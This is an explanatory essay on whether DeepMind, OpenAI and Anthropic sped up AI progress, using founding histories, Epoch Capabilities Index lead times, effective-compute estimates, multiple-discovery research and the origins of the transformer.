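# Did the labs founded to build artificial general intelligence speed up AI progress?

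## What an AGI lab is, and what it would mean to speed up progress

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people, though researchers have not agreed on a definition or a test for it. Three companies began with the aim of building AGI or the expectation that it was coming: DeepMind in London in 2010, OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015 and Anthropic, also in San Francisco, in 2021. All three have built some of the most capable AI systems. Whether AI would have advanced as fast without them is disputed. The question matters because people at all three thought the technology could do great harm, and if their labs sped it up, they left less time to prepare for it.

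An AGI lab, in what follows, is an organisation whose founders made building AGI, or preparing for it, the purpose from the start.

### The three labs

Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video-game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, spoke publicly about the aim of building AGI in August 2010, at a futurist conference called the Singularity Summit. Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis was nervous and stalled just before saying "AGI". That November he officially founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Their plan was to solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis recalled in a talk, reported by McDowell (2026), that investors were "quite confused". Legg said in *DeepMind* (2022), the company's podcast, that people in the field would roll their eyes and walk away at the mention of AGI. DeepMind raised £2m, including £1.4m from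 the investor Peter Thiel, and Google bought the company for $600m in January 2014.

OpenAI's founding announcement in December 2015 described it as a non-profit that would advance "digital intelligence" to benefit humanity as a whole (OpenAI, 2015). Sam Altman and Elon Musk were co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever was research director, and Greg Brockman was chief technology officer. Donors committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny part of it in the first few years. The announcement uses the term "human-level AI" but never "AGI". In a private message to Musk that June, Altman had described the mission more bluntly as creating "the first general AI" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*).

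OpenAI's founders repeatedly expressed fear of Google in those emails. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. This was a partial counterfactual argument, since Altman assumed AI would arrive with or without a new lab and considered only who should own it, not whether a second contender would make it arrive sooner. By February 2016 Musk was complaining that DeepMind caused him "extreme mental stress". In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they shared his worry about an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, according to the excerpts in *OpenAI Email Archives*.

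Musk later testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that the lab exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page had accused him of favouring humans over digital life, as Roytburg reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026). Musk was a party to the case and was recalling an eleven-year-old quarrel. The jury didn't have to assess his account because it found that he had sued too late, according to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026). The emails of 2015 and 2016 are better evidence, and they leave little doubt that the fear was real.

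The emails are much weaker evidence of whether it was justified. Nando de Freitas, a senior DeepMind researcher at the time, called most of what they allege about the company "absolute rubbish", in a statement carried by The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024). According to Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo believes that Hassabis meant to reach AGI first and then use Google's lead to work on safety, and that OpenAI's founding ruined that plan. If Kokotajlo is right, OpenAI turned one lab's lead into a race. But he was not at DeepMind, and nobody can know whether Google would have paused to work on safety.

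Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice-president of research, founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela, who had run safety and policy at OpenAI. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. Anthropic dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. In its first funding announcement that May, Anthropic (2021) called itself a safety and research company, and Dario Amodei said the goal was "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems". The announcement doesn't use the term AGI either. Anthropic counts as an AGI lab because its founders expected very powerful general systems and set out to make them safe, partly by building them.

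### The organisations without that aim

Most AI research in these years happened elsewhere. University groups, including Geoffrey Hinton's in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio's in Montreal, had kept working on neural networks through decades of neglect. Google started a deep-learning team, Google Brain, in 2011. Facebook set up Facebook AI Research (FAIR) under Yann LeCun in 2013, and the Chinese search company Baidu opened a deep-learning institute the same year. Microsoft Research was older than all three. Many people at these companies hoped for human-level machines, but their employers mainly wanted better search, translation, speech recognition and advertising.

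They were also far better equipped than the newcomers. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks, and that FAIR had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. DeepMind limited each researcher to 50 and had rented 5,000 from Google Brain for its Go-playing program. These figures come from emails that OpenAI (2024) published during its dispute with Musk. Sutskever was guessing about the other labs in a message arguing for more hardware, so the exact ratios are unreliable, though the ordering is probably right. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, agreed in pre-trial testimony that Google was by far the dominant player in machine learning around 2015, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*. Part of that strength came from DeepMind, which Google owned by then, but Google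 Brain would have existed without it.

### What goes into progress

A lab can speed up AI progress only by changing the inputs to that progress, usually listed as compute, algorithms, data, people and money.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that developers spend on training a model. Algorithms are the methods they use, and a better method reaches the same performance with fewer operations. Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the method. If a lab trains with ten times the operations and its new method needs only a third as many for the same result, its effective compute grows thirtyfold. Data is whatever the model learns from, such as text, images or records of games. Some methods generate their own data. In self-play, copies of a program compete against each other and learn from the results, which Sutskever described in 2017 as getting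 "something out of nothing". Labs also need people to find better methods, and money to pay for those people and for chips.

Even the researchers doing the work were unsure how much each input mattered. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that the field lacked key ideas, which come from top people, and that big computer clusters were useful but less important. Sixteen months later he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. He argued that breakthroughs had come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose their train of thought if they wait longer, so hardware speed limits what they can discover. He also argued that universities had kept pace with Google as long as nobody could make many GPUs work together on one experiment. Once several groups had learned to do that, the smallest competitive cluster became ten to a hundred times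 larger.

Sutskever thought at the time that less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough to build AGI. Anthropic alone spent nearly that much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

A new lab may add to these inputs or just move them around. Sutskever came from Google, and Musk testified that Page and Hassabis did everything they could to keep him there. Brockman's notes from early 2016 record rivals' offers to the same small group of researchers, including one of about $1.25 million a year from FAIR. Hiring a scientist from another employer doesn't increase the number of scientists, though he may get more done in the new place. Musk insisted that OpenAI announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would look hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending.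 Donors who would otherwise have funded something else did add to the total money going into AI, at least to the extent that they actually paid.

### Three things "accelerated" can mean

The most modest claim is that a particular advance came earlier. If a lab publishes a result in March 2020 that an independent rival would have reached in March 2021, the lab brought that result forward by a year. If nothing else depended on it, the world after 2021 looks much the same either way.

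Saying that the rate of progress rose is a bigger claim, because the gap then keeps widening. As an invented example, suppose effective compute at the frontier (in the most capable systems of the day) would have tripled every year, but because of one lab it quadruples. After five years it has grown 1,024-fold instead of 243-fold, which puts the field about 16 months ahead of where it would have been. After ten years the field is more than two and a half years ahead. A single early result can also raise the rate if it persuades investors to put in money they would otherwise have kept.

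The labs may instead have changed which kind of AI came first. DeepMind spent its early years on programs that learned to play games. In 2017 Sutskever still expected the final steps to AGI to come from agents competing in simulated worlds. A year later OpenAI began the series of language models that led to its bet on sheer size. When researchers and chips move from robotics to language, language systems improve faster and robots more slowly. Someone who measures progress mainly by language tests will see an acceleration, although part of it comes only from that move.

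AGI labs can also slow everyone else down, because a discovery that a university group would have published may stay inside a company for years. Hodson found DeepMind researchers complaining about the layers of internal approval they needed before submitting a paper. Sutskever wrote in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime.

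### Why the aim alone cannot be the cause

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, tried to list every active AGI project in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), and counted 45. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum searched more widely for *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2020), and counted 72, in 37 countries. By the new method, 70 projects had already been active in 2017, so most of the increase came from the better search.

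The 2020 list includes DeepMind and OpenAI, along with Cyc (founded by Doug Lenat in 1984), a Ukrainian project called WILLIAM, and several one-person projects run from GitHub pages. Fitzgerald and colleagues did not try to measure what any project contributed to capabilities. But apart from DeepMind, OpenAI and some groups inside large technology companies, hardly any of the 72 went on to build a system near the frontier. Secrecy does not explain this, since 33 of the 72 had put code online for anyone to use.

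Even among large projects, the aim of building AGI does not explain progress. Two of the four largest projects in 2020, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were trying to simulate brains in Lausanne, and neither produced a leading AI system. In the 1980s, the US government spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which sought general advances in AI. It failed to meet its own goals, as the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, points out.

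An organisation did not need to aim for AGI to contribute to major advances in AI. Google Brain is not on the list, yet its researchers helped invent the transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models. The surveys do not allow an overall comparison of the two kinds of organisation, because Fitzgerald and colleagues left out deep-learning work unless the people doing it named AGI as their goal. They wrote that including the rest would have overwhelmed everything else.

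The aim of building AGI could change the inputs to AI research, such as talent. Hodson suggests that DeepMind's greatest accomplishment may have been hiring the best people early and keeping them, and many of its employees felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google. Musk told Altman that the whole point of OpenAI's launch announcement was to attract talent. A stronger version of this argument is that only believers in AGI would have pushed so hard towards general systems while the idea was still embarrassing, and that ordinary companies would have reached them decades later. This is plausible for 2010, when Legg's colleagues were walking away, but harder to defend for later years, when large companies had both the chips and a commercial reason to build better language systems.

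By then the two kinds of organisation were becoming harder to tell apart. Even the 2020 list includes Baidu Research, Microsoft Research AI, Tencent's AI lab and a project at Facebook. In 2023 Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind, led by Hassabis, which presents AGI as where the technology is heading. Musk started his own lab, xAI, the same year. In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta, Facebook's parent company, would pursue general intelligence, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have declared the same goal. Comparing labs that aim to build AGI with labs that don't therefore works best for the years before 2023.

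### Critics of the term

Some critics think that "AGI" was never much of a research goal. AI Now traces the term to 1997, when people used it to mark a contrast with the rule-based "expert systems" that were then dominant, and argues that companies such as OpenAI revived it in the 2010s and turned it into marketing. Its strongest evidence is the agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. AI Now argues that because the term is so vague, companies can always say they are close to AGI, which keeps investment flowing and gives governments an excuse not to deal with the AI that already exists. It also cites researchers who say that the preoccupation with AGI encourages bad science.

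The complaint that "AGI" is vague is fair, and it is a good reason to judge the labs by what their systems could do on a given date rather than by their distance from AGI. AI Now also relied on doubts, common among researchers in early 2025, that larger versions of existing models could get much further. That part of its case now looks weaker. The marketing theory fits OpenAI after ChatGPT far better than it fits the founding of DeepMind in 2010, when the term "AGI" put off investors and colleagues.

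Even if "AGI" is only a slogan, talk of it sped up progress if it drew in money that would not otherwise have gone into AI. AI Now comes close to saying this when it argues that the people most vocal about AGI's dangers did as much as anyone to speed up the industry. It doesn't estimate how much money the term brought in, and an estimate would be hard to make because, by AI Now's own account, working products like ChatGPT made the promise of AGI believable.

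## How to estimate what one lab contributed

Nobody can rerun the past fifteen years without OpenAI or DeepMind, so any estimate of what a lab contributed has to rely on indirect evidence. The obvious first step is to measure how far behind the next lab was.

### Lead time

Lead time is the time between one organisation reaching a level of capability and the next one matching it. We can estimate how much sooner a level was reached because of a lab by removing that lab's models from the record and finding when another organisation first reached it.

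Estimating one lab's contribution requires a single scale for models that were given different tests. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends, publishes one called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. Epoch AI's researchers fit a statistical model to results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests. Because many models have taken several of the same benchmarks, the researchers can estimate both how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. A score is meaningful only relative to other scores, because Epoch AI set the scale by arbitrarily assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. In theory, though, a ten-point rise is an equally large improvement anywhere on the scale.

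OpenAI released GPT-4, which has an ECI score of 126.2, on 14 March 2023. No other developer had a model at that level until 29 February 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which scores 126.5. Leaving out OpenAI's models therefore delays that level by about eleven and a half months. If Anthropic's models are left out too, the delay is fourteen months, until an updated version of Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024. Without Google DeepMind's models as well, it is about sixteen months, until Meta's Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024. That last step removes too much, since even without DeepMind, Google would still have had Google Brain.

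The same procedure gives shorter gaps for later OpenAI models. The scores below, with 90% ranges in brackets, come from data that Epoch AI accessed on 1 September 2026.

| Model to match | First match by another developer | Gap | First match outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023: 126.2 (120.8–130.1) | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic), February 2024: 126.5 (122.1–128.9) | 11½ months | Llama 3.1-405B (Meta), July 2024: 129.0 (124.7–130.8) | 16 months |
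| o1-mini, September 2024: 136.6 (133.0–138.0) | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek), January 2025: 139.7 (137.3–140.8) | 4 months | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025: 150 (fixed) | Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind), November 2025: 153.1 (151.3–155.1) | 3½ months | Grok 4.20 (xAI), February 2026: 152.1 (149.3–154.1) | 6 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026: 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), June 2026: 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | 7 weeks | None by 1 September 2026 | Over 4 months |

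The estimate of GPT-4's lead depends heavily on where its true score falls within its range. If it is at the bottom, Anthropic matched GPT-4 after five months, in August 2023, with a cheaper model called Claude Instant. If it is at the top, nobody outside OpenAI matched GPT-4 for eighteen months, until Google DeepMind updated its Gemini models in September 2024. If all three labs are excluded, the gap could be between eleven and a half and twenty-one months. These bounds are crude because they use only the central score for each rival. For o1-mini, the same method gives a gap of six weeks to four months.

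GPT-5.5 Pro's seven-week lead is close to meaningless. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress is less than two points, and the range for GPT-5.5 Pro's score is six points wide. Epoch AI also refits the whole index when new results come in, so old scores drift a little. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place by 161 to 160. An Epoch AI analysis in July put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, and by September Claude Fable 5 led again.

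The order of the labs also depends on which tests are used. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Claude Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

A deeper problem with close races is that separate estimates for each lab cannot be added up to get the effect of all of them. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra shared first place with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The next month, newer models from the same two companies topped the index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Removing either company from the record hardly moves the frontier, so the method credits each with almost nothing, even though removing both lowers it. Similarly, in the GPT-5.5 Pro row, removing OpenAI delays the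 frontier by seven weeks, but removing all three labs delays it by more than four months.

That makes the downward trend in lead times hard to interpret. Epoch AI counts 17 models that led the index between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. (It ends a model's lead even when the same company's next model overtakes it, so GPT-5 gets only 61 days.) Perhaps no single lab matters much any more. Or perhaps the labs now push each other so hard that they all catch up quickly, in which case the group matters more than it used to.

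### What followers learn, and what labs hide

The deletion method keeps every other lab's release dates the same, although the followers learned from the leader. Anthropic is the clearest case. Its founders had worked on language models at OpenAI, and it is very unlikely that they would have released Claude 3 Opus when they did if OpenAI had never existed. Meta's engineers could study years of published OpenAI research. Even a lab that learns no details gains a lot from knowing that something works, since it can stop trying the alternatives and ask investors for money with more confidence. So the gap in the record is probably shorter than the delay would have been without the leader.

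The labs think this kind of learning is important. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that fuller disclosure risked handing rivals a roadmap. Safety wasn't the only motive, since he also cited commercial sensitivity, but both reasons assume that just describing what Anthropic does would speed up its competitors.

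Release dates can push the estimate the other way. The ECI dates a model by its release, but a follower may have had an equally good model in-house for months before the leader released its own. METR's inventory of Anthropic models included one from 2022 that the company never released, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. The public gap overstates the real one if the follower holds back its models for longer than the leader does, and understates it if the leader holds them back for longer.

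Including a lab's internal models can considerably change an estimate of its progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argued that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had been steady apart from one jump, but that the internal models rule this out. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes three unreleased models on Anthropic's charts, the latest well above anything the company had released.

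A partial remedy is to compare models before release. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pretraining loss over time, and Anthropic's chief science officer replied with Anthropic's curve (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Curves like these can include models that customers never see. But as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code or solve science problems.

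Two more biases affect the last column of the table. Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek-R1 are open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers tune such models more aggressively for benchmarks, which would make them look closer to the frontier than they are. The public index also has no scores for models from before 2023, so it can't be used to date the earlier advances that established these labs.

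For GPT-4, the learning effect probably outweighs the other effects, because the first lab to catch up consisted largely of people who had learned to build such models at OpenAI. Eleven and a half months is therefore more likely to be too low than too high as an estimate of how much sooner a model like GPT-4 arrived because of OpenAI. The later gaps are too small, and the labs too closely connected, for this method to show much about what any one lab contributed.

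### Turning resources into time

Estimating a lab's contribution from its lead time works only if a rival caught up. Another approach is to identify what the lab added, such as a better training method or more chips, and estimate how long the field would have taken to make the same progress without it.

The calculation uses effective compute, which is operations multiplied by efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* graphs capability against training compute. A better method, such as a good filter for training data, shifts the curve left by the size of its efficiency gain.

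Suppose effective compute at the frontier grows exponentially, so that its natural logarithm rises by *g* each year. A lab then does something that lifts effective compute by a fraction *x*, and the rise lasts. The logarithm jumps by ln(1 + *x*). Ordinary growth would have needed ln(1 + *x*) / *g* years to get that far, so:

time saved = ln(1 + *x*) / *g*

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. In 2024, Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán, also of Epoch AI, estimated that training compute itself grows four to five times a year. If we take 4.5, effective compute grows 4.5 × 6 = 27-fold a year, and *g* is ln 27, or about 3.3. For a lasting doubling of effective compute, *x* = 1, so the saving is ln 2 / 3.3 = 0.69 / 3.3 = 0.21 years, or about two and a half months.

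A method that makes training 30% more efficient brings AI progress forward by only about a month. A lab would have to multiply the field's effective compute by 27 to bring progress forward by a full year.

The answer depends heavily on *g*, which is uncertain. According to 机器之心, McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, took 3.3 × 10^25, so the compute used in Anthropic's training runs has probably grown by a factor of less than 4.5 a year. In the extreme case where training compute doesn't grow, *g* falls to ln 6, or 1.8, and a doubling saves about four and a half months.

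On the other hand, efficiency may now be improving much faster. According to The Indian Express, METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. If *g* has risen in the same proportion, from 3.3 to about 6.3, a doubling saves less than six weeks. A fixed contribution saves less time when the field moves faster, so a doubling would have saved more in the slower years before 2020.

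The estimate depends heavily on how long a lab's benefit to the field lasts. If another group would have found the same method two years later, the benefit is gone after those two years. Resources the lab brings in count only if they are new to the field, not taken from another AI company.

The value of *x* can also change with scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that the transformer's advantage over the older design it replaced grows with model size. An efficiency gain that looks modest in one year's small experiments may be enormous five years later. Using a constant *x* would badly undervalue an invention like the transformer, and somebody calculating in 2017 would have had no way of knowing that its advantage would grow.

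### Would someone else have found it?

How long a contribution lasts depends on whether others would have made it. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). Ogburn and Thomas reasoned that talent is probably about as common in one generation as in the next, so the timing of an invention must depend mostly on when its ingredients become available, after which somebody will put them together.

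Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that independent repetition is the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries credited to one person would have had more discoverers if others hadn't stopped work when they saw the result in print. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 involved two discoverers and 51 involved three. Merton still saw great scientists as important. He found that Lord Kelvin took part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, and suggested that a genius does the work of many other scientists, each of whom would have done one part of it later.

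A strong lab could have sped up AI progress by producing many results early and in one place, even if others would eventually have produced every one of them.

Lists of multiple discoveries leave out the discoveries that only one person made, which weakens them as evidence of inevitability. Derek de Solla Price showed how much this matters in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) by comparing discoveries to apples that people pick at random, with an average of one picker per apple. Out of 1,000 apples, chance alone gives 184 with two pickers and 61 with three, close to Merton's 179 and 51. It also leaves 368 with exactly one picker and 368 with none. On this model, 58% of the discoveries made have a single discoverer, without whom nobody would have made them in the period. The numbers Merton took as a sign of inevitability are therefore also compatible with luck playing a large part.

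Even if someone else would have made the same discovery, they might have made it much later. In about a third of Merton's cases, ten years or more separated the first discovery from the last, and in only a fifth did they all fall within a single year. A decade matters far more in AI than in the history of calculus, because it separates programs that could barely label photographs from systems that write most of their developers' code.

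Simultaneous discoveries let researchers compare what happens when different teams publish the same finding. Michaël Bikard's *Idea Twins* (2020) describes a way to find them automatically, by looking for papers from about the same time that later scientists regularly cite side by side. His *Made in Academia* (2018) used such twins to compare universities with companies. Each discovery in the sample had come from at least one academic team and at least one industrial team. Inventors were 23% less likely to cite the academic paper in their patents than the industrial paper reporting the same finding. So a finding's effect can depend on who publishes it. If a university group had published what OpenAI published, but a year later, companies might have acted on it more than a year later than they did.

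All of this evidence comes from discoveries that a person or a small team could make with fairly ordinary resources. A new training trick is similar, and with thousands of researchers at work, someone else is likely to discover it too. But very few organisations can pay for a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars, and their leaders must believe it will work. The argument from multiple discovery is therefore weaker for expensive training runs than for new ideas.

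### If compute is the limit, or ideas are

Even if we knew that a lab had brought an advance forward by two years, we would still have to ask whether later advances also came earlier. In a 2023 online forum debate about whether AI safety researchers were too hard on OpenAI, one participant illustrated this issue by describing two deliberately extreme worlds.

In the first world, the date AGI arrives depends only on when chips become cheap enough, and no lab can change it. OpenAI's work only makes intermediate systems such as GPT-3 and GPT-4 appear earlier than they otherwise would, which gives researchers something to study and everyone else a warning.

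In the second world, compute is irrelevant and progress consists of a sequence of insights, each of which makes the next possible. If OpenAI has one of these insights early, all the later ones come sooner. OpenAI also draws attention to the approach, so other people start on the next steps earlier. The warning is much less valuable in this world, because the models that shocked the public would have appeared eventually anyway, with just as much progress left to make. The participant thought both worlds were fictions but that ours was closer to the second, and guessed that OpenAI had shortened the timeline by three to seven years.

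Another participant objected that the time before AGI is useful only once researchers have something like the real system to work on. If safety research from before language models was mostly a dead end, then developing language models sooner made the useful period start earlier as well as end earlier. Whether OpenAI left people with less useful time to prepare then depends on whether it shortened the interval between language models and AGI. The participants tended to think that interval was roughly fixed, because language models are impressive enough to attract the effort that leads to AGI.

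This objection concerns the harm acceleration does, so it leaves open whether acceleration happened, and the two worlds still differ on that. The growth rates above suggest a mixture, with better methods accounting for 1.8 of the yearly rise of 3.3 in the logarithm of effective compute and more operations for 1.5. METR's findings at Anthropic point towards methods as the larger source in the most recent year.

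A lab can also speed up progress in the compute-limited world. It has little control over the price of chips, but it can raise money to buy more of them. A lab that persuades investors to spend billions of dollars on hardware brings AGI closer even if ideas make no difference. So OpenAI could have sped up progress through its fundraising in this world and through its discoveries in the other.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) connects the two worlds by treating ideas as partly a product of compute. In its model, *A* is the efficiency of training methods, *E* is the compute that researchers spend on experiments, and efficiency improves according to

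d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) · *E*^λ

Both β and λ are positive. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that the difficulty of finding further improvements rises faster as methods get better. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Efficiency can therefore keep growing at a steady rate only while experimental compute keeps growing.

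If the equation is roughly right, a lab's discoveries matter mainly in the years just after it makes them, while its effect on investment matters for much longer. This weakens the claim that OpenAI's insights moved the whole field forward for good. Suppose a lab's discovery suddenly doubles *A* while experimental compute grows as before. The next improvements are now harder to find, so *A* grows more slowly for a while and drifts back towards its old path. If the lab instead attracts money that makes *E* grow faster year after year, efficiency also grows faster for as long as the money lasts.

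The model may not be right. Its equation comes from economists' work on research in general and treats improvements as interchangeable, so a small saving counts the same as an invention that opens up a new field. An insight that others would have missed for ten years doesn't fit well into a smooth curve. But the model at least makes the disagreement precise. People who think OpenAI's early work sped up AI by years have to believe that some insights were both rare and necessary for what came next.

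### Why there is no clean comparison

A medical trial compares patients who received a treatment with patients who did not. The closest equivalent here would be to compare AGI labs with similar organisations that did not aim for AGI, but the labs have influenced those organisations too. Any company that competes with the labs reads their papers, hires their staff and reacts to their products, so its record doesn't show what it would have done without them. The AGI labs have also influenced each other. OpenAI's founders started it partly out of fear of DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their own lab. When OpenAI published its loss curve in November 2026, Anthropic responded within two weeks.

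Of the 72 AGI projects that Fitzgerald and colleagues counted in 2020, only a few ever came near the frontier. Comparing OpenAI, one of those few, with a typical corporate laboratory would therefore overstate what AGI labs usually achieve. The ECI cannot correct for this, because Epoch AI concentrates on models that might be at the frontier and requires at least four benchmark results for each, which excludes projects that produced nothing.

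Hardly any leading firms are left that don't aim to build artificial general intelligence. Every developer in the last column of the table had declared that aim, though Meta did so only six months before it released Llama 3.1-405B.

Mistral AI, a French company, is probably the closest to an exception. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that he did not believe in AGI. Mistral Large 2 passed GPT-4's score on 24 July 2024, one day after Meta's model did. But in Epoch AI's data, no Mistral model reaches the level of o1-mini until April 2026, more than nineteen months after OpenAI did, and none reaches the level of GPT-5. Mistral may have fallen behind because it wasn't aiming for AGI, or because it has had far less money than its American rivals. Mensch also came from DeepMind, one of the labs founded to build AGI.

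## The transformer: methods that came from universities and Google

Eight people working at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models, in June 2017. DeepMind and OpenAI existed by then, but neither invented it. Its ideas came from university groups and Google researchers working on translation, and spread through papers, staff moves, released models and imitation. Among the major advances since 2012, the transformer is the best evidence that AI could make a large leap without an AGI lab.

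### From Toronto to Google

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student at the University of Toronto, trained a neural network to label photographs, working with fellow student Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. They entered the network, AlexNet, in an annual contest on ImageNet, a collection of labelled images that Fei-Fei Li's university group had assembled. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Few of its parts were new. Researchers had used convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image, since the 1980s. But AlexNet was much bigger than most of its predecessors, and Krizhevsky trained it in under a week on two gaming graphics cards.

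DeepMind, then two years old, had no part in creating AlexNet. Hinton and his students formed a company and auctioned it in December 2012. DeepMind, Microsoft and Baidu all bid, but Google won with $44 million, as the journalist Cade Metz recounts in *Genius Makers* (2021). Sutskever joined Google through the sale.

In September 2014, Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le published a method at Google for turning one sequence into another, such as an English sentence into a French one. They used long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had developed in the 1990s. An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a running memory after each word. In Google's system, one LSTM compressed the English sentence into a single list of numbers, and another wrote the French sentence from that list. The system learned to do this from examples, without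 the phrase tables that translation programs then relied on. A group of these networks scored 34.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 33.3 for a conventional system.

This step was a multiple discovery of the kind Merton described. Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues, most of them in Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal, had published a similar two-part network three months earlier. Nal Kalchbrenner and Phil Blunsom at Oxford had built a related translation model in 2013.

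Squeezing a whole sentence into one list of numbers works badly when the sentence is long. Dzmitry Bahdanau, a student visiting Montreal, solved this problem with Cho and Bengio. Their network keeps a separate list of numbers for each source word. Before it writes each new word, it scores every source word for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the lists. This method, which they called attention, raised their network's BLEU score on an English–French test from 17.8 to 26.8. They posted the paper nine days before Sutskever's appeared. Two years later Google put a system that combined LSTMs with attention into Google Translate, so an idea from a university reached a mass-market product without going through an AGI lab.

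LSTMs were still slow to train. They have to finish with one word before they can start on the next, which wastes chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. The transformer gets rid of the running memory and uses attention for nearly everything. From each word it computes three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value, and stacks them for the whole sentence into tables *Q*, *K* and *V*. It then computes

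Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

The product *QK*ᵀ compares each word's query with every word's key. Dividing by the square root of *d*, the length of a key, keeps the scores from getting too large, and the softmax function turns them into weights that add up to one. Each word's output is then a weighted average of all the values. A chip can do this for every word at the same time. The largest version scored 28.4 on English–German translation, more than two points above the previous best. It trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs, which a well-funded university group could have afforded.

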